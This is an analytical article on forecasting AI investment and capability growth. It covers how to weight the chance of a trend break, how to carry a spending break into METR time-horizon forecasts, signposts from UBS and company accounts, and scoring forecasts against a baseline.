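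Employees of AI companies have the most direct experience of new models. But Cotra writes in the comments on *AI Timelines* that some of them had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025, as one would expect from their incentives and social circle. She gives more weight to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, who work closely with the latest models and, in her view, think more carefully about the arguments. These engineers aren't neutral either, since people who worry about AI are more likely to choose such jobs.

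A self-interested forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. The semiconductor industry used Moore's law as a shared plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If Nvidia convinces its suppliers that demand will double, they build factories, and the chips become available. Such a forecast can increase the supply of chips, but it cannot make customers pay for what the chips produce.

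### How two reports handle disagreement

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* and the RAND review, published in April 2026, cover much of the same evidence but treat disagreement very differently. Epoch AI makes one main forecast, that present trends will mostly continue. It names three kinds of event that could change them: a shift in how society handles AI, such as tighter regulation or a loss of investor confidence; a shortage of chips or energy; and a change in how companies develop AI, such as automated research. It acknowledges that AI researchers have widely different expectations but says little about why.

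This lets anyone easily check Epoch AI's growth rates and quantities for 2030 against the results. But Epoch AI gave no probability for any of the three kinds of event, so readers can't tell whether it considers a break before 2030 unlikely or nearly as likely as not. The report states that its conclusions are the authors' own, but Google DeepMind commissioned it and would probably welcome the conclusion that growth can continue, so it helps that readers can inspect the calculations.

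Sarma and colleagues divide experts into groups and ask what would settle the disputes between them, without making a forecast themselves. One dispute is between those who think larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI and those who think it needs a new approach. The best evidence here would be whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle truly unfamiliar problems, not just whether their test scores rise. Sarma and colleagues doubt that early evidence can settle how quickly AI will spread through the economy, because fast adoption with little measured effect on productivity fits both sides' predictions.

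The review's independence is harder to judge than RAND's funding statement suggests, because AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the text. Researchers directed the models and checked what they wrote. They noticed no systematic bias in the models' errors but acknowledge that the models might share blind spots. RAND paid for the review from its own income and from philanthropic gifts, and says its donors had no influence on the findings.

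The RAND review is much more useful than Epoch AI's report for finding cruxes, but less useful for predicting a break in AI spending. It rates capital investment as one of the most robust signals, despite its own warning about circular reasoning, and largely assumes that investment will continue on its present path. It mentions tighter credit, technical limits and a public backlash as possible causes of a long slump, but does not develop that scenario.

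## Writing the forecast and checking it against new data

AI spending in 2028 could plausibly be anywhere from $1.1 trillion to $1.96 trillion. A range that wide is hard to plan around or check afterwards unless the forecaster says how likely each part of it is. If a break is possible but not established, the forecaster can estimate the chance of a break in each year, calculate the value the series would reach after each break, and weight the results by their probabilities.

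### Mixing the possible paths

The October 2026 guidance that Fitzgerald collected from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft has a midpoint of $730 billion for the year. Suppose their spending grows by 60% a year until a break and by 10% a year afterwards, and that there is a 25% chance of a break before each year if none has happened yet. These rates are invented. If p is the yearly chance, the probability that the break comes just before the kth year is

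(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p

because the trend must first survive k − 1 years.

| Break | Growth in 2027, 2028 and 2029 | Spending in 2029 | Probability if p = 25% | Probability if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 10%, 10%, 10% | $0.97 trillion | 25% | 10% |
| Before 2028 | 60%, 10%, 10% | $1.41 trillion | 19% | 9% |
| Before 2029 | 60%, 60%, 10% | $2.06 trillion | 14% | 8% |
| None by 2029 | 60%, 60%, 60% | $2.99 trillion | 42% | 73% |

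With a 25% chance, the mean is about $2.06 trillion, though the baseline forecast of $2.99 trillion is still the most likely outcome. Lowering the chance to 10% raises the mean to $2.57 trillion and makes the baseline far more likely than the other three outcomes combined.

The forecaster should publish the whole table because the mean alone doesn't show what they expect to happen. In the 25% case, the mean grows by 47.5% in 2027, 40.5% in 2028 and 36% in 2029, which resembles a damped trend even though spending doesn't slow gradually on any of the four paths.

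For a trend that began in 2023, the duration rule gives a starting value of 25% for the yearly chance of a break, or 12.5% for a slowdown alone if half of all changes are upward. The chance can differ from year to year. Companies have already announced increases for 2027, so a forecaster might give a break before 2027 only a 5% chance and keep 25% for each of the next two years. The mean is then $2.35 trillion.

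The growth rate after the break is also a guess. If the break began with a 21% fall, like the one in American communications investment in 2001, and 10% growth followed, the lowest outcome would drop from $0.97 trillion to $0.70 trillion. The mean would drop from $2.06 trillion to $1.83 trillion, a smaller change than if the yearly chance of a break were lowered from 25% to 10%.

The forecaster also has to say beforehand what will count as a break. One possible rule is that growth must stay below 33% for two years in a row. That threshold is halfway between 60% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, since √(1.6 × 1.1) = 1.33. Requiring two years prevents a single slow year from counting, but it means that nobody can confirm a break that happens before 2029 until the companies publish their accounts for 2030.

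### Carrying a break into another series

AI developers need computing power to make better models, so a forecaster who allows for a break in spending should allow for one in AI abilities too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon.

In their model, a system's time horizon depends on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and the computing power used for research and training both grew at roughly constant rates. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, the two growth rates are proportional:

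future growth of time horizon = future growth of computing × (past growth of time horizon ÷ past growth of computing)

Growth here means the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If the growth rate of computing halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes built with the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines, which flattened slightly for the largest models. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each set of results, and 95% after an adjustment for models that were too small or too large for the amount of text they learned from. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive because it covers only two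 families.

The forecast bases future computing power on OpenAI's own projection of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that computing power per dollar will keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's computing power stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% success, the delay would be about seven years.

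The delay is longer at 80% because AI systems have further to go, so more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose growth falls to a fraction f of its old rate after s years. A milestone that would have taken T years then arrives late by

(T − s) × (1/f − 1)

years. If growth falls to a third of its old rate after two years, a milestone three years away is delayed by two years, and one five years away is delayed by six.

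These delays apply only if AI does not speed up its own research. In the main model, progress in algorithms depends on computing power for experiments and not on the number of researchers, so thousands of automated researchers would make no difference. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human staff, whose number keeps growing when growth in computing power slows. In that version, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But if AI agents multiplied the research workforce, the delay could be much shorter.

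Diminishing returns would lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that each increase in training compute helps a little less than the last, the delay in reaching 50% success on one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

Later data raise a doubt about the proportionality. The doubling time for METR's time horizons has shortened since 2023, while Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown a steady fivefold a year. Unless spending on experiments sped up, time horizons have grown faster without a matching speedup in compute growth. A forecaster who uses the formula now should try more than one past ratio.

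The formula can still be used to connect a forecast of spending to a forecast of the time horizon. Suppose computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, and spending growth falls from 60% to 10% a year at the break. Computing would then grow 1.43 times a year instead of 2.08 times, which roughly halves its growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If the time horizon was doubling every seven months before the break, it would be 35 times its 2026 level in 2029 with no break. If its growth slowed in the same proportion as computing's, it would be 19, 10 or 5.7 times that level, depending on whether the first year of slower growth was 2029, 2028 or 2027.

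These outcomes have the same probabilities as the corresponding rows for spending, because one event causes both. A forecaster who made the two forecasts separately could predict rapid growth in AI abilities in a scenario where the spending that was supposed to pay for them collapses.

### Signposts

The yearly chance of a break should change as evidence arrives, and signposts make it harder to ignore unwelcome evidence. According to Asianet Newsable, UBS said in November 2026 that a turning point in AI investment could be approaching if AI laboratories' revenue growth slows meaningfully, cloud utilisation (the share of computing capacity that customers use) weakens, or falling AI costs fail to attract enough extra use to fill new capacity. Asianet Newsable's *UBS Projects AI Investment Surge to 1.4 Trillion Dollars by Year 2027* reports a similar list, which includes capacity growing faster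 than demand.

Neither report gives numbers for these conditions, so two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether growth had slowed "meaningfully". The table lists suggested thresholds for two of the conditions.

| UBS's signpost | Measure | Latest result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories' revenue growth slows | Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with the previous quarter | 48% growth | Below 10% in two successive quarters |
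| Cloud utilisation weakens | Azure (Microsoft's cloud) revenue, compared with a year earlier, and the price of renting AI chips | 48% growth; rents up about 30% in 2026 | Below 35% in two successive quarters, with rents lower than a year before |

Growth of 10% a quarter is 46% a year, within the range of forecasts for spending growth in 2027. Below that rate, the laboratories' revenue could be growing more slowly than the spending it is meant to justify. Combining the two companies' revenue avoids mistaking customers' moves from one to the other for a slowdown, but OpenAI's figures still come from unnamed sources.

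Cloud companies don't usually publish utilisation, so the second threshold needs a substitute. Azure's growth rose from 40% at the start of 2026 to 43% and then 48%, and 35% is clearly below all three. Slower growth alone would be ambiguous, because it could come from weak demand or from chips arriving late during a shortage, and Microsoft said in April that it expected to be short of capacity at least until the end of 2026. Rents would help distinguish the two causes, since late chips would keep them high and weak demand would push them down.

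The forecaster should also write down how much each signpost would change the forecast. Suppose revenue growth would fall below the threshold in 60% of the years before a break and in 10% of other years. The likelihood ratio is 6, so seeing this fall would raise a 25% chance of a break to 67%. Not seeing it has a ratio of 0.4/0.9 and would lower the 25% chance to 13%. If both signposts appear together, the forecaster shouldn't multiply their full ratios, because a fall in demand would probably cause both.

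All of UBS's signposts are signs of a downturn, but a forecast also needs some that could raise it. The first could come in early 2027, when the four companies give spending guidance for the year. Growth of 60% would take their spending to $1.17 trillion. Their guidance in January 2026 was about 12% lower than what they now expect to spend, so if they are equally cautious again, guidance of about $1.02 trillion would fit the 60% path. Anything much higher would suggest faster growth. Fitzgerald already thinks spending of $1 trillion in 2027 is likely.

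A return to positive free cash flow can be a sign of a break in spending. The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027* reports an October 2026 UBS forecast that spending growth could peak in 2027, and says investors expect free cash flow to turn positive again in 2028. Either faster sales or a sharp cut in capex could cause that, so a forecaster would need to check the companies' accounts to see which had happened.

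### Telling a deviation from a break

One slow year is rarely enough to show whether a trend has broken. Suppose that, about two times in three, random variation leaves the yearly growth factor within roughly 15% of its underlying value. A forecaster who gave a 25% chance of a break before 2027 then sees growth of 20% that year. This is much closer to the 10% expected after a break than to the 60% expected without one, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a break rises to 64%. Growth of 35% would instead lower the probability slightly, from 25% to 20%, because it is about equally far from both rates.

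Microsoft's shortfall in the third quarter of 2026 is a smaller version of the same problem. It spent $45.2 billion instead of $50 billion and blamed late deliveries. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* explains that the late capacity comes from contracts with other companies to supply Microsoft with AI chips as a service, and that Microsoft now expects it in the first half of 2027.

The explanation alone is weak evidence, because a company that had quietly cut its plans might also blame its suppliers. But other facts support the explanation. Azure's growth sped up during the quarter, which would be unlikely if customers were losing interest. Microsoft's capex had also dipped before, to $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which the company attributed to normal variability and the timing of leases. Capex then recovered to about $41 billion in the second quarter.

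Late deliveries, unlike a break, also imply that the missing spending will turn up later. Microsoft's new forecast of $170 billion for 2026 leaves about $52 billion for the fourth quarter. If Microsoft kept spending at that rate and the delayed $5 billion was spent too, the total for the first half of 2027 would be $109 billion. It should be higher, since NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* reports that Microsoft's finance chief expects capex to rise again in early 2027. A total well below $109 billion would mean that the equipment was still late or that Microsoft had cut something else. The suppliers' accounts could show which, because their order books would still include late deliveries but not cancelled ones.

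In April, Microsoft forecast capital expenditure of $190 billion for 2026. The figure was $175 billion by July and $170 billion by October. If all three count spending in the same way, the latest delays explain only a quarter of the reduction, which is one reason to doubt that the spending has only been delayed. However, establishing a break would require showing that Microsoft's growth stayed low after the late capacity arrived.

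Even that would be a break at only one company. The $4.8 billion shortfall was about 2% of what the four companies spent in the quarter, and their combined spending was 84% higher than a year earlier. Alphabet also spent less than analysts expected ($51.4 billion instead of $55.1 billion, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*), but it kept its full-year forecast.

### A break declared after a few weeks

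A July 2026 preprint on memory scarcity makes a much bigger claim on less evidence. It argues that customers switched in the second quarter from using as many tokens as possible to rationing them, and that growth rates measured before the switch describe a period that is over. The preprint states that its data from after the switch cover only weeks. It still treats earlier demand projections as upper limits and puts the chance of an industry crash at 25%, up from an initial 15%.

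The preprint's evidence includes companies that used up a year's AI budget in months and a survey in which 60% of businesses were limiting their AI spending. Businesses are also likely to set limits when their use of AI is growing very quickly, so this evidence has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The preprint also reports that traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, was still speeding up in late June.

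To show a break in demand, the preprint would need to separate two quantities:

tokens used = number of tasks × tokens per task

If customers gave AI three times as many tasks in a year but used 40% fewer tokens on each, total tokens would grow 1.8-fold. That is below the roughly twofold yearly growth needed to fill the planned data centres, according to the preprint, even though customers would be relying on AI more. The preprint acknowledges the difference between token use and the number of tasks but has no data on tasks from after the switch. A convincing case would show growth in tasks and customer spending slowing together for at least two quarters, at several providers, while AI companies had spare capacity.

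The preprint reasonably proposes testing for a break by waiting for two quarters of new data. The first quarter did not support a break. From July to September, Google Cloud's growth rose from 82% to 103%, Azure's rose from 43% to 48%, and the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 48%. These figures measure revenue rather than tokens, but revenue pays for data centres. The second quarter of data will be complete in early 2027. Until then, the author could have kept the old forecast and given the break a modest probability, instead of treating the break as the new starting point.

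### Scoring against the baseline forecast

A forecaster who departs from the baseline should find out later whether it helped. If A is the actual result, F the forecast and B the baseline forecast made on the same day, one useful score is

1 − |ln(F/A)| ÷ |ln(B/A)|

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast as accurate as the baseline scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0. Because the score uses logarithms, a forecast of half the actual result counts as an equally large error as a forecast of double.

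UBS's *Can AI power the market even higher?*, from November 2025, put global AI capex at $423 billion for 2025 and forecast $571 billion for 2026, growth of 35%. UBS had raised the 2026 figure to $820 billion by June, according to investingLive's *AI fiscal spending and credit growth to drive markets higher UBS says* (2026), and to $1 trillion by November. For a baseline, take growth of 55%, which analysts estimated for six large companies in 2025. That gives $656 billion. If the result is $1 trillion, the score is

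1 − ln(1,000/571) ÷ ln(1,000/656) = 1 − 0.56/0.42 = −0.33

so the original forecast did a third worse than the baseline. UBS may have changed what it counts as AI capex between the two dates, which would change the score. But the baseline does better for any result above $612 billion, and four companies alone are on course to spend at least $720 billion.

Forecasts are comparable only if they were made equally far ahead. UBS's November 2026 forecast for 2026 will almost certainly prove more accurate than its November 2025 forecast for the same year, because it was made when the year was nearly over. A forecaster should therefore keep every dated version of a forecast.

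This score also rewards forecasters for giving their median, which may differ from their mean. In the example with a 10% yearly chance of a break, the mean for 2029 is $2.57 trillion but the median is $2.99 trillion, the same as the baseline. A forecaster who submitted the median would score 0 whatever happened, and the score would not reflect the 27% chance of a break.

Probabilities need a separate score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a break happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of a break to each of four unrelated series, and one of them breaks. The forecaster's total score is 3 × 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.75. Someone who continues all four trends gives each break a probability of zero and scores 1. Someone who uses a base rate of 12.5% for each series scores 0.81.

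The forecaster who gave a break a 25% chance did best overall but worse than the other two on the three series that did not break. If the record covered only one series and a few years without a break, allowing for a break would look like a mistake.
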